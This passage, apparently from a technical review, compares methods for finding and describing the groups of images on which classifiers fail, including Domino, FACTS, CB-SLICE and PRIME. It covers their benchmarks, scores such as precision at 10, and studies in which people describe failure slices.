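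The age task also shows how much the result depends on the repair. In the study of failure directions, doubling the weight of the true minority groups gave 56.9%. In the D3M study, sampling the true groups equally often gave 75.6%. The two studies used similar data and started from similar accuracies, so most of the 19-point difference probably comes from how strongly each repair changed the training.

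ImageNet has no group labels for these biases, so Jain and colleagues had to create them. They looked at the most extreme images from Auto-D3M's analysis of a class and described the difference in words, for example whether someone was holding the fish in a picture of a tench. They then sorted the class's 50 test images by hand according to this description, and did the same with the validation images so that they could compare D3M using these groups with the fully automatic Auto-D3M.

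| ImageNet class | Bias | Ordinary training | Auto-D3M | D3M, groups sorted by hand |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Red wolf | Red coat | 22.6 | 39.3 | 52.4 |
| Tench | Person present | 78.1 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Cauliflower | Not cooked | 63.6 | 79.4 | 79.6 |
| Strawberry | Not on a plate | 35.6 | 50.5 | 51.9 |

Sorting by the written description helped considerably for the red wolf and the tench, but hardly at all for the other two classes. The comparison favours the hand-sorted groups, because the same description also defines the test groups. With about 25 images in a test group, the standard error can be as high as 10 points. The experiment shows that a person's description can guide a repair on unannotated data, but measuring the result still required manual annotation.

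### When one repair makes another failure worse

All these measurements are harder to interpret when a dataset has several biases. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li and colleagues found that reducing a classifier's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns of a similar problem with unidentified shortcuts.

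*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers an explanation that treats the classifier's decision as a vote among cues. Suppose the bird itself contributes 1.5 votes for the right class, and the background and a watermark contribute two votes each, for the right class when they match it and against it when they mislead. The classifier is right if the votes for the right class outnumber the votes against it.

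| Test images | Original total | Background ignored | Both cues ignored |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither cue misleads | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Only the background misleads | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Only the watermark misleads | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Both cues mislead | −2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Before the repair, a helpful background outweighs a misleading watermark, so the classifier gets images with both right. Once it ignores the background, it gets them wrong. The lowest total in each column still rises, from −2.5 to −0.5 and then to 1.5. Alavi proves that, in this simplified model, accuracy on the worst combination of cues never falls as a repair covers more cues, although accuracy on other combinations can fall.

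A test that groups images only by background would miss the new failure. If the watermark matches the class in 90% of the images, the classifier would fail on only a tenth of each background group, and those errors would look like ordinary mistakes.

Alavi tested the prediction on a version of Waterbirds with watermarks. Making the classifier ignore the background raised accuracy on the worst combination from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered it from 97.3% to 93.5% on birds with only a misleading watermark. Removing the watermark's influence instead of the background's lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on birds with only a misleading background.

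The harm was much greater in pictures of cats and dogs with eight artificial cues. After a repair that covered four of the cues, accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

On UrbanCars, which has a misleading background and a misleading object, JTT removed the accuracy gap due to the background and raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 71.2%. But the accuracy drop due to the misleading object grew to 16.4 points. Neither a background score nor a single worst-group score over all combinations would show this increase, so Alavi recommends reporting accuracy for every group.

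The voting model may not describe all classifiers. *MiMu* (2025) suggests that adding a weak shortcut can make a model rely less on a strong one, and treats the interaction as an open question. Alavi's paper is also a single-author preprint, and according to its AI-use statement, AI tools helped draft the proofs and implement the experiments, so independent replication would be valuable.

### Correct descriptions and unsuccessful repairs

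Alavi's own repair, MD-PEEL, tries to remove a cue by editing the training images. It compares captions of images the classifier gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with captions of images it classifies confidently. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses about context, such as the background. The program tests these hypotheses by editing the images and checking whether the classifier's scores change. If they do, it retrains the classifier on edited images with their original labels.

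MD-PEEL correctly identified the background on Waterbirds, both cues on UrbanCars and gender on CelebA. Alavi then compared two ways of making the edits. One mapped the description to exact operations based on how the benchmark's images were made, such as swapping the background behind the bird. The other used an image generator. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Data | Ordinary training | Exact edits | Generated edits |
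|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 74.1 | 93.5 | 80.0 |
| UrbanCars | 20.0 | 94.1 | 72.0 |
| CelebA | 44.8 | not available | 42.8 |

The method finds its descriptions the same way for both kinds of edit, but the scores differ by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and 22.1 on UrbanCars. The generated edits often failed to change the cue. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted background edits changed the true kind of background.

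On CelebA, the correct description, "gender", led to no improvement. In one of three runs, a check on the quality of the edits rejected the direct change of gender and left only edits to beards and to an irrelevant feature. In the other two runs, the check rejected every edit, so the program returned the original classifier. Judged by worst-group score, "gender" would seem a useless description, although B2T's "man" led to about 90% on the same benchmark with group DRO.

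Alavi also tested whether choosing the right edits matters. On Waterbirds with watermarks, applying edits at random from the available set gave 76.3%, compared with 98.0% for MD-PEEL's choices and 66.5% for ordinary training. Random edits account for about a third of the gain, and the rest depends on identifying the right cues. On a text task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, training on all 12 available kinds of rewriting gave 64.7% accuracy, compared with 62.8% for MD-PEEL's selection, so a description of the failure may not improve the repair when engineers can apply every plausible edit.

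## Recovery of known groups, and accuracy on new images

"Gender" correctly described the bias in CelebA, but using it did not improve Alavi's repair. Two kinds of test avoid this problem by not retraining the classifier. In a recovery test, the experimenter knows which group the classifier fails on, hides the group labels from the method, and checks whether the method finds the group. DEXTER's F1 comparison of word lists was a simple recovery test. The other kind measures the classifier's accuracy on new images collected or generated to fit a description.

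### Precision at 10

Most recovery tests use a score called precision at 10. A slice discovery method ranks the images in each slice by how strongly they belong to it. Let $P_{10}(i,j)$ be the share of the top ten images in slice $j$ that belong to known group $i$. The score pairs each of the $l$ known groups with its best slice and averages the results:

$$\text{precision at 10} = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \max_j P_{10}(i,j) .$$

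Suppose a method returns three slices for Waterbirds, and their top ten images are as follows.

| Slice | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Other images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 8 |

The best slice for waterbirds on land is A, with 0.8, and the best for landbirds on water is B, with 0.5, so the score is 0.65. Slice C matches neither group well, but extra slices can't lower the score, and each one could raise it by matching a group by chance. The score also does not depend on any words that come with a slice.

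### Domino and its benchmark

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced both a slice discovery method and a large benchmark for testing such methods. Domino needs only the classifier's answers, the true class labels and CLIP's vectors for a set of images. It assumes that each image comes from one of several slices, and that each slice has its own typical region of CLIP's vector space, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of classifier answers. If $z_i$ is the vector of image $i$, $y_i$ its label and $\hat y_i$ the classifier's answer, Domino looks for the slices that maximise

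$$\sum_i \log \sum_j p_j \; \mathcal{N}(z_i;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)\, \big[P_j(y_i)\, P_j(\hat y_i)\big]^{\gamma} ,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of images in slice $j$ and $\mathcal{N}$ is a bell-shaped distribution around the slice's centre $\mu_j$.

The constant $\gamma$ controls how much the classifier's mistakes affect Domino's slices. Two photographs of birds in a forest may have similar vectors, even if one shows a waterbird that the classifier misclassifies as a landbird and the other shows a landbird that it classifies correctly. With $\gamma = 0$, Domino would sort by appearance alone and put both in the same slice, while a large $\gamma$ separates them.

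To describe a slice, Domino subtracts the average vector of the slice's most common class from the slice's own average vector. It then picks the phrase whose text vector has the largest dot product with the difference. B2T makes a similar subtraction, but it compares all the mistakes in a class with all the correct answers. Domino can describe several slices of one class separately.

The benchmark has 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a classifier and one or more known slices on which the classifier does badly. The data are photographs from CelebA and ImageNet, chest X-rays, and recordings of the brain's electrical activity. To plant a problem, Eyuboglu and colleagues made a subclass rare, introduced a correlation between the class and another attribute, or gave a subclass an unusual number of wrong labels. They kept a trained classifier only if its accuracy was at least 10 points lower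 on the planted slice.

A trained classifier may also fail on groups that nobody planted, and a method would get no credit for finding one. Some settings therefore use simulated predictions, in which errors outside the planted slice occur at random. This makes the scoring fairer but the classifiers less realistic.

Eyuboglu and colleagues report that Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, they also checked how well Domino described the slices. Domino ranks thousands of candidate phrases for each slice, and the next table shows how often the planted slice's name, or a synonym, ranked first or in the top ten.

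| Kind of slice | Name ranked first | Name in top ten |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rare subclass | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Wrong labels | 39.0% | 48.7% |

This result depends directly on the description's wording, unlike a worst-group score after retraining. It can also be too strict. If the planted slice were "forest", the more exact "bamboo forest" would probably count as wrong.

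Domino's mixture model did much better than older methods on rare and mislabelled subclasses, with a precision at 10 of 0.639 on photographs, about twice that of GEORGE. On correlation slices, it lost to a trivial baseline that groups images by true label and prediction, so all waterbirds that the classifier calls landbirds go together. When a single strong correlation causes most of the mistakes, such a group is already nearly the right slice. Waterbirds and CelebA both have this kind of bias, which makes them poor benchmarks for telling slice discovery methods apart.

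### FACTS: strengthening the bias first

The same weakness appears in the results of *FACTS*, by Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues. Their method trains a new network with a strong penalty on large weights, so that it relies even more on the spurious correlation. Sagawa and colleagues had found that such a penalty lowers worst-group accuracy in ordinary training, and FACTS uses this effect deliberately.

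To choose the strength of the penalty, FACTS measures how much the probability of the correct label varies within each class and picks the strength that gives the highest average variance. A high variance suggests that the network has separated the bias-aligned images from the bias-conflicting ones. For example, if a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for 95% of a class and 0.1 for the other 5%, the variance is 0.030. If the second probability were 0.8, the variance would be only 0.0005. FACTS then clusters each class separately, using both CLIP's vectors and the biased network's raw class scores.

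The researchers compared FACTS with Domino and with failure directions, the separator-based method of Jain and colleagues. NICO++ contains photographs of six classes in six contexts, such as grass, water or dim light. Each class has one usual context and five unusual ones. The percentage in the table is the strength of the correlation between a class and its usual context. All scores are precision at 10.

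| Benchmark | Failure directions | Domino | FACTS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| NICO++, 75% | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| NICO++, 90% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| NICO++, 95% | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

FACTS and Domino tie on the two familiar benchmarks, but FACTS scores more than twice as high as Domino on NICO++. The failure directions method can return only one failure per class, so it could not have found most of the 30 groups in NICO++.

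The 0.9 on CelebA is much stronger evidence that FACTS recovers known groups than the perfect scores on Waterbirds, where random slices would also score well. FACTS divides each class into 36 slices, and half of the Waterbirds test images in each class are bias-conflicting. The best of 36 random sets of ten waterbirds would contain about eight waterbirds on land on average, for a score of about 0.8. On CelebA, only 180 of the 2,660 blond people in the test set are men, so the best of 36 random sets of ten would contain about three men on average.

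CLIP contributed little to the result on NICO++. At 95% correlation, clustering by CLIP's vectors alone reached 0.38, clustering by the biased network's scores alone reached 0.58, and clustering by both reached 0.62. The slices therefore come mainly from a network that FACTS trained to be biased, not from the classifier being audited. They show where the data could mislead a classifier, but a particular classifier may not fail there.

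Yenamandra and colleagues named some of the slices with B2T's caption keywords. For the bird class, which usually appears on grass, the slices with the lowest accuracy were "bird: water" (21%), "birds: sunset" (22%) and "birds: trees" (33%). "Sunset" is a reasonable name if the planted context was dim light, although they scored the slices but not the names.

### CB-SLICE and named concepts

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, argue that words from a separate captioning model may have little to do with how a classifier reached its prediction. Their method works with concept bottleneck models, which first predict a list of concepts, such as "black bill" or "forest", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. A person can change one concept by hand and see how the predicted class changes.

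CB-SLICE looks only at validation images that the model gets wrong, and proceeds in three steps.

1. For each class, it finds the ten concepts with the greatest influence on the model's answers for these images. If $\hat c$ is the predicted probability that a concept is present, $\hat y$ is the model's answer as a set of class probabilities, and $\hat y_0$ and $\hat y_1$ are its answers with the concept set to absent or present, the influence is

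$$(1-\hat c)\, D(\hat y_0 \,\Vert\, \hat y) + \hat c\, D(\hat y_1 \,\Vert\, \hat y) ,$$

where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

2. It clusters the images by the model's scores for these concepts. Two additional losses encourage each cluster to contain images with the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts.
3. It describes each cluster with the concepts that would most change an image's cluster membership if someone altered them.

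The researchers compared CB-SLICE with five other methods: Domino, GEORGE, HiBug2 (which searches through combinations of attributes), Spotlight (which looks for dense regions of high loss), and k-means (a standard clustering algorithm). The table shows the results for Waterbirds, where "purity" is the share of all images in the matched slices that belong to the known groups.

| Method | Ordinary network: precision at 10 | Ordinary network: purity | Concept model: precision at 10 | Concept model: purity |
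|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Domino | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| GEORGE | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| HiBug2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| k-means | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| CB-SLICE | – | – | 0.83 | 0.76 |

Domino's precision at 10 on Waterbirds was 1.0 in the FACTS paper but only 0.53 here on an ordinary network, probably mainly because the images differed. FACTS used the usual test set, which has 642 waterbirds on land. Konforti and colleagues rebuilt the validation set to have the same skew as the training data, so only 44 of its 3,696 images show waterbirds on land. They also limited Domino to four slices. A precision at 10 therefore means little without the size of the hidden group and the number of slices.

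CB-SLICE has an easier task because it discards correctly classified images. Judging by the accuracies in the paper, the concept model makes about 95 mistakes on this validation set, and 16 of them are waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land make up 17% of the images CB-SLICE clusters but 1.2% of the images available to the other methods. Konforti and colleagues suggest that this focus on mistakes explains much of CB-SLICE's advantage. Running k-means on the same misclassified images would show how much the concepts add.

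On the ordinary network, about half of Domino's top ten images came from the right group, but its purity was 0.05, meaning that 95% of the images in the matched slices came from outside that group. A phrase based on a slice's average vector could easily describe those other images instead.

The paper compares keywords only through examples. In one slice, the model mistakes landbirds for waterbirds. B2T and Domino give background words such as "beach" and "ocean", while CB-SLICE gives concepts such as "medium size" and "no black bill". The researchers point out that the model correctly classifies about 80% of landbirds on water, so the background cannot be the whole explanation. About 94% of the birds annotated "medium size" are waterbirds, so a wrong size prediction is a plausible additional cause. An engineer could not learn this from B2T's words, and a worst-group score would not reflect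 the added information.

For a slice of women's faces in CelebA, B2T's explanation was "native" and Domino's was "man". Both look poor, but the comparison used CB-SLICE's own slices, and Konforti and colleagues limited Domino to phrases based on CB-SLICE's list of concepts.

That list included all four kinds of background in Waterbirds, so it already contained the answer. CB-SLICE also cannot audit an existing ordinary network. An engineer would have to train a concept model on the same data, and its failures may differ from the network's. In these experiments, the ordinary network correctly classified 75.0% of waterbirds on land, compared with 47.7% and 63.6% for the two concept models.

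### Planted failures in chest X-rays

Medical images often come with written reports and technical records that could help identify a failure. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, extended Domino to use them. They trained classifiers on chest X-rays with one of three planted problems:

- a correlation between the absence of a collapsed lung and the presence of medical devices;
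- very few side-view X-rays among the patients with an enlarged heart;
- wrong labels for 30% of the frontal X-rays with an abnormal finding.

For each problem they repeated the experiment 100 times, with 1,000 training images and 300 test images. The table shows precision at 10 for the best of up to five slices. The baseline is the share of all misclassified images that have the planted attribute.

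| Information used | Devices | Side view | Wrong labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Image | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and technical record | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Report and technical record | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| Technical record | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Baseline, no slices | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

The technical record alone did best on side views, but it states the view directly, so the method did not have to infer it. With wrong labels, the images alone did no better than the baseline. When Liu and colleagues clustered only the misclassified images in that setting, precision more than doubled for nearly every kind of information, though this was a single preliminary run. The result supports the idea that CB-SLICE also gains a lot from clustering only misclassified images.

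The method describes a slice by looking for words that are more prominent in the reports and records of its misclassified images than in those of correctly classified ones. It found "tube" and "line" for the devices, "lateral" for the side view, and "portable" for the wrongly labelled frontal X-rays. The researchers count "portable" as a success because portable X-rays are frontal. But many frontal X-rays are not portable, so the word describes only part of the problem even if the slice is right. A hospital that read it literally might inspect its portable machines.

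### B2T's ROC comparison

Precision at 10 covers only the ten top-ranked images in a group. Kim and colleagues used ROC curves to test how well B2T's keywords pick out the known minority images in CelebA and Waterbirds. An ROC curve plots the share of minority images above each cut-off in a ranking against the share of other images above it. Kim and colleagues report that B2T does better than JTT, Domino and failure directions.

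This fits the retraining results, where B2T also beats JTT. The ROC test is also closer to what retraining needs, since group DRO requires a label for every image, not just ten good examples. But B2T's words have an advantage on these benchmarks, because once someone knows that the relevant attribute is the background, CLIP can sort nearly any picture by it, whereas JTT uses only a list of mistakes.

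Ranking a whole class is much harder on NICO++. Average precision is 1 when every bias-conflicting image ranks above all the others. At 95% correlation, FACTS had an average precision of 0.31, compared with 0.20 for failure directions and 0.06 for a random order.

### PRIME: from tags to failures

The methods above first find a set of images, and some then describe it in words. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2024) starts with the words. A tagging model lists what each photograph shows, such as "grass", "zoo" or "orange", and a program measures the classifier's accuracy on images that share up to four tags.

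If $A_c$ is the accuracy on class $c$ and $A_S$ is the accuracy on images of that class with all the tags in set $S$, the set counts as a failure when

$$A_S \le A_c - a \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_{S \setminus t} \ge A_S + b_{|S|} \;\text{ for every tag } t \text{ in } S .$$

The second condition removes unnecessary tags, because dropping any tag must leave an easier group. For Living17, a part of ImageNet with 17 broad animal classes, the researchers set $a$ to 30 points and required at least 30 images per group. They set $b$ to 10 points for two tags, 5 for three and 2.5 for four. The search found 132 failures in less than five minutes.

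One of them concerns foxes. The classifier identified 81.96% of all foxes correctly, but only 47.83% of foxes in dry grass. Among groups of at least 30 images, the smallest that gives this figure has 46 images, 22 of them classified correctly. Accuracy was even lower, at 35.29%, for foxes in a zoo in pictures tagged "white", which could refer to the fox or to something else in the picture.

100 tags give about four million combinations of up to four, so some groups could have low accuracy by chance even after PRIME excludes the small ones. The paper calls the accuracy drops found by the search "train drops", so the search also seems to use the classifier's own training images. Rezaei and colleagues therefore collected unseen images with the same tags and measured accuracy again. On Living17, about 86% of the failures still showed a drop of at least 25 points. On a CelebA task of telling young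 people from old, about 79% showed a drop of at least 20 points.

On the unseen images, the classifier was right on about 70% of apes with any one of the tags "hang", "branch" and "black", about 55% with any two, and 41% with all three. B2T scores its keywords one at a time, so it could easily miss a failure that depends on a combination of tags.

A large drop in accuracy may be due to wrong labels rather than the classifier. PRIME's failures for the class "cat" include the tags "zoo" and "bengal tiger". If those photographs show real tigers, they are mislabeled, like the bees that B2T found labeled as flies in ImageNet.

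### How well a description fits its images

Rezaei and colleagues also measured the fit between each description and its own group of images. They use CLIP to compute the similarity of every image to the description, and report three numbers:

- the average similarity, which should be high;
- its standard deviation, which should be low if the images have the described features in common;
- the area under an ROC curve that compares images in the group with other images of the same class.

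The last of these is the most useful. It is the probability that a random fox from the group fits the description better than a random fox from outside it. "A photo of a fox" would have a high average similarity but an area of only about 0.5.

PRIME did better than Domino on all three measures across several datasets. The difference is plain from the descriptions, as Domino's phrases for the fox class included "a photo of the titanic sinking" and "a photo of oil shale". This may be partly because Domino had to return about as many failures as PRIME, whether or not it had found that many clear ones.

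Rezaei and colleagues also question finding slices by distance in CLIP's space. They found that two CelebA faces sharing at least five annotated attributes were farther apart than a random pair in 34% of cases. Any cluster based on distance is therefore likely to include images without the attribute that somebody wants to name.

None of the three measures uses the classifier's answers. A phrase can fit its images perfectly and still describe a group that the classifier handles well, so the measures are useful only alongside accuracy.

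### Generated and edited images

A correct description should also predict failures on new pictures. Rezaei and colleagues chose two hard and two easy sets of tags for each class in Living17, had ChatGPT turn each set into a caption, and generated 50 pictures per caption. The classifier did worse on pictures from the hard captions. This test doesn't require tagging the new pictures, but it depends on the generator, which may draw an ape hanging from a branch less clearly than an ape against the sky.

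Editing existing pictures gives more control. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (Mansouri, 2026) chooses groups without producing written descriptions, but the experiment that follows would suit them well. Mansouri cut waterbirds out of pictures with water backgrounds and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Accuracy was 93.2% on another water background and 40.6% on land. The pasting was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the 52.6-point gap.

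Foxes in dry grass might also be smaller or farther away than other foxes, and PRIME's figures cannot rule that out. Moving the same fox from dry grass to snow would separate the effect of the background from those of size and distance. Swapping backgrounds also revealed a weakness on waterbirds on water, a group that had looked safe because the classifier was right on 92.0% of the original pictures.

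### Comparison with the retraining test

The rankings from these tests partly agree with the retraining results. B2T beats JTT in both, and GEORGE, which gains little from retraining on CelebA, does poorly at recovery on Waterbirds. But GEORGE is among the best methods in the CB-SLICE paper's tests on MetaShift, a set of images of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors. With one type of concept model, it scores 0.83, compared with 0.82 for CB-SLICE and 0.70 for Domino.

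Rankings can also change with the measure. On the ordinary network for Waterbirds, Domino scores higher than HiBug2 on precision at 10 (0.53 against 0.25) but lower on purity (0.05 against 0.25). The UNBOX paper's table of retrained classifiers omits Domino, FACTS, PRIME and CB-SLICE, while DEXTER and UNBOX have no published precision at 10. Comparing these two sets of methods on Waterbirds would be easy. It would only require ranking the pictures by their similarity to UNBOX's "branch" and counting how many of the top ten belong to each true group.

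Recovery tests, like the retraining test, need a benchmark with annotated groups. Measuring accuracy on new images doesn't require knowing the groups in advance, and it tests the classifier that the description is about. For example, if group DRO had already repaired a classifier, its accuracy on new pictures of blond men would show that "man" no longer described its failures.

Testing on new images can also distinguish vague descriptions from exact ones. If a classifier fails on waterbirds in forests but not on green lawns, the description "green surroundings" will wrongly predict failures on lawns.

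Testing a serious failure takes few new photographs. If accuracy on a class is 82% and falls to 48% on the described images, about ten new photographs are enough for the gap to be twice its standard error. A fall to 72% would take about 80. Someone still has to find photographs that fit the description without choosing the ones that look difficult. The test also covers only the failures that a method has proposed, so a recovery test on planted groups is a better way to estimate how many it misses.

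## Studies with people

Measuring a classifier's accuracy on new images can show whether a description of its failures is true, but not whether people would arrive at a true description by looking through its mistakes. Johnson and colleagues asked people to describe slices, then checked each description against the model's accuracy. Earlier studies had mostly checked whether people could find a description that fit the pictures, not whether the model did badly on other pictures of that kind.

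### Describing slices from pictures

The model was a ResNet-18 with no planted failures, trained to recognise the objects in everyday photographs from MS-COCO. The researchers chose airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli, and counted a mistake whenever the model missed one of these in a photograph that showed it.

The 15 participants were computer science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field, or had practical experience. Each described 12 slices, giving 180 descriptions. The slices came in equal numbers from Domino, from a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, and from a baseline that picked misclassified photographs at random. PlaneSpot uses the model's own internal features and its confidence instead of CLIP's vectors. The baseline stands in for an engineer scrolling through mistakes in no particular order. Participants did not know which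 algorithm had produced each slice.

For each slice, participants saw 20 photographs with the model's mistakes outlined in red. They described one group on which the model might do badly, marked the photographs that belonged to it, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. In a pilot study, participants could write what they liked and often joined two groups, as in "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal", so the final instructions asked for only one.

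The researchers checked each description in three steps.

1. CLIP ranked the photographs of that object by their similarity to the description.
2. The researchers looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fit. They followed a written guide and did not know which algorithm lay behind the description or how often the model was wrong on the photographs they kept. For "a photo of people feeding a giraffe", the guide required a person in the picture and food in the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth.
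3. They compared the model's accuracy on these photographs, $\hat\Phi$, with its accuracy on the 100 photographs closest to a plain prompt such as "a photo of a giraffe", $\hat D$.

A description counted as correct if

$$A(\hat D) - A(\hat\Phi) > 0.2 .$$

The researchers left out 44 descriptions for which they found fewer than 15 matching photographs. The counts below fit the percentages, standard errors and total in the main paper, but its appendix gives slightly different numbers for Domino and PlaneSpot.

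| Source of the slice | Descriptions checked | Correct | Share correct | Photographs that fit, out of 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random mistakes | 51 | 18 | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 41 | 20 | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 44 | 32 | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's lead over random mistakes is statistically significant (p = 0.0007), but PlaneSpot's is not (p = 0.38). The test appears to treat all the descriptions as independent, although three people described each slice and each person described 12 slices. The evidence for Domino is therefore probably somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

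The exclusions also affected the algorithms unequally. The researchers dropped 19 of the 60 descriptions for PlaneSpot and 16 of the 60 for Domino, but only 9 of the 60 for random mistakes. If all the dropped descriptions were wrong, the shares of correct descriptions would be 53% for Domino, 33% for PlaneSpot and 30% for random mistakes. Domino would still be well ahead, but PlaneSpot would have almost no advantage over random mistakes.

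### Descriptions that fit the pictures but are wrong

Participants found the slices from both algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, easier to describe than random mistakes, and their descriptions of the slices fit about four more photographs each. But a better fit did not make a description more likely to be correct. Across these slices, the rank correlation between the number of matching photographs and correctness was only 0.06. Descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the slices.

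Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms look for mistakes. Suppose a test set has 200 photographs of giraffes behind fences and the model gets 180 of them right. An algorithm could collect the 20 mistakes into one slice, which anyone would reasonably describe as "giraffes behind fences". The description fits every photograph in the slice, but the model is right on 90% of the photographs in the test set that fit it.

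People also described the same slice differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 10 of the 40 Domino and PlaneSpot slices, one of which they all recognised as broccoli on pizza. Two of the three agreed on 18 slices, and none agreed on the other 12. Even these counts are generous, because two annotators compared the descriptions in pairs and the researchers treated a pair as equivalent if either annotator did. Of the 120 pairs, 48 met this standard, but both annotators considered only 26 equivalent.

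The participants were not experts on the subject of the photographs. Johnson and colleagues point out that clinicians, for example, might interpret slices of medical images differently. Several participants wanted to see more photographs than the 20 in the slice, and one wanted to retrieve others to check how good a description was.

### How the choice of photographs affects the check

The check depends on which photographs CLIP retrieves, and CLIP seems to favour pictures that show an object plainly. The model found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in 58% of all broccoli photographs. A group of broccoli photographs with 60% accuracy would therefore count as a failure, although the model does slightly better on it than on broccoli in general. For skis, accuracy was lower on the retrieved photographs (62%) than overall (74%).

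Johnson and colleagues used the retrieved photographs for comparison because the photographs for each description came from the same kind of search and probably had the same bias. When they used the whole class for comparison instead, fewer descriptions counted as correct, but their main conclusions held.

They also tried a search on five descriptions that ranked photographs by how much better each matched the description than the plain class prompt. Of the photographs it retrieved, 75% fit the description, up from 48% with the ordinary search. Among the photographs that fit, the model's accuracy was 30%, compared with 47% for the ordinary search. The search method alone changed the measured accuracy by 17 points, nearly as much as the 20-point gap required to count a description as correct. Someone checking a borderline description should draw photographs at random from the group where possible.

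### Ratings of DEXTER's reports

Participants in that study wrote their own descriptions, whereas in the DEXTER paper, Carnemolla and colleagues asked people to judge reports a language model wrote about the age classifiers. They recruited 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid each 50 cents for a questionnaire that took about ten minutes.

The workers rated four reports, two on the classifier with the planted gender bias and two on the one trained on balanced data. They scored how well each report described the presence or absence of bias, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). GPT-4 rated the same reports under the same instructions.

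| Report | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ages 20–29, biased classifier | 4.20 | 4.29 |
| Ages 20–29, balanced classifier | 3.89 | 4.80 |
| Ages 50–59, biased classifier | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Ages 50–59, balanced classifier | 3.88 | 4.19 |
| Mean | 4.01 | 4.48 |

These ratings are high, but the workers already knew the answer. For the first report, they were told that an overrepresentation of men had introduced a gender bias, then asked whether the report identified it accurately. They could answer by looking for a mention of men. The ratings therefore show that people found the reports consistent with what they already knew, but not that anyone would have discovered the bias by reading them.

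People who know the answer can also easily overlook a report's other claims, such as those about skin tone and facial features. The report on people in their fifties still received 4.10, even though its first criticism of the biased classifier, that it favours youthful characteristics, has nothing to do with the planted bias.

A fairer test would hide the bias from workers and ask them which of the two classifiers a report described. Guessing would be right half the time, so a higher score would show that the report was informative. Paying 100 workers at the same rate would cost only $50.

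Carnemolla and colleagues conclude that the ratings from people and GPT-4 are statistically equivalent to within half a point. This conclusion looks too strong, since the means differ by almost half a point and the gap for the second report is 0.91. Even close agreement would not show that GPT-4 could replace human readers in a fairer test, because GPT-4 was also told in its instructions whether the classifier was biased.

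Another part of the questionnaire compared DEXTER's generated pictures with those of an earlier method, DiffExplainer. Workers judged how each picture resembled the part of a real photograph that mattered to the classifier, and they answered "none" less often for DEXTER. This comparison did not test the written descriptions. UNBOX lists human validation among its contributions, but its reported experiments use only automatic measures.

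### Tools that let people search for failures

Other studies have given people more control over the search. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) tested AdaVision, a tool that retrieves pictures to match a written topic, with 40 participants. Each completed one round with the tool's suggestions and automatic labelling, and one without them. Participants found failures in strong models, including a large vision transformer that associated kitchen countertops with microwaves and witch hats with cauldrons. They found testing easier with the full tool. Because they can look at matching pictures straight away, they are more likely to notice a wrong description than someone who sees only a fixed slice.

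In *VLSlice* (2023), 22 participants collected slices with either the new tool or a comparison interface. Those using the new tool collected larger and more coherent slices. That is useful for someone gathering examples, but Johnson and colleagues' results suggest that a slice's coherence is a poor guide to whether the model does badly on it.

The evidence from 2025 is weaker. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that four practitioners compared HiBug2 with its predecessor on photographs of bear species, and all four preferred HiBug2 on every criterion. If each had chosen at random between the two, all four would have picked HiBug2 on a given criterion one time in 16. The study also measured only preference, not whether the practitioners' beliefs about the model were correct.

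*VISLIX* (2025) describes experts examining a car detector with a tool that writes explanations of data slices. The experts could correct these explanations, for example by changing "red bus" to "bus", and test their own ideas. One expert suspected that snow caused errors, searched for cars in snow, and adjusted a slider until the slice contained five false detections and eight missed cars. The detector found only three cars correctly in this slice, giving a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27. These counts are small, and the expert seems to have set the slice's boundary while looking at the errors, which could make snow look more harmful than it is.

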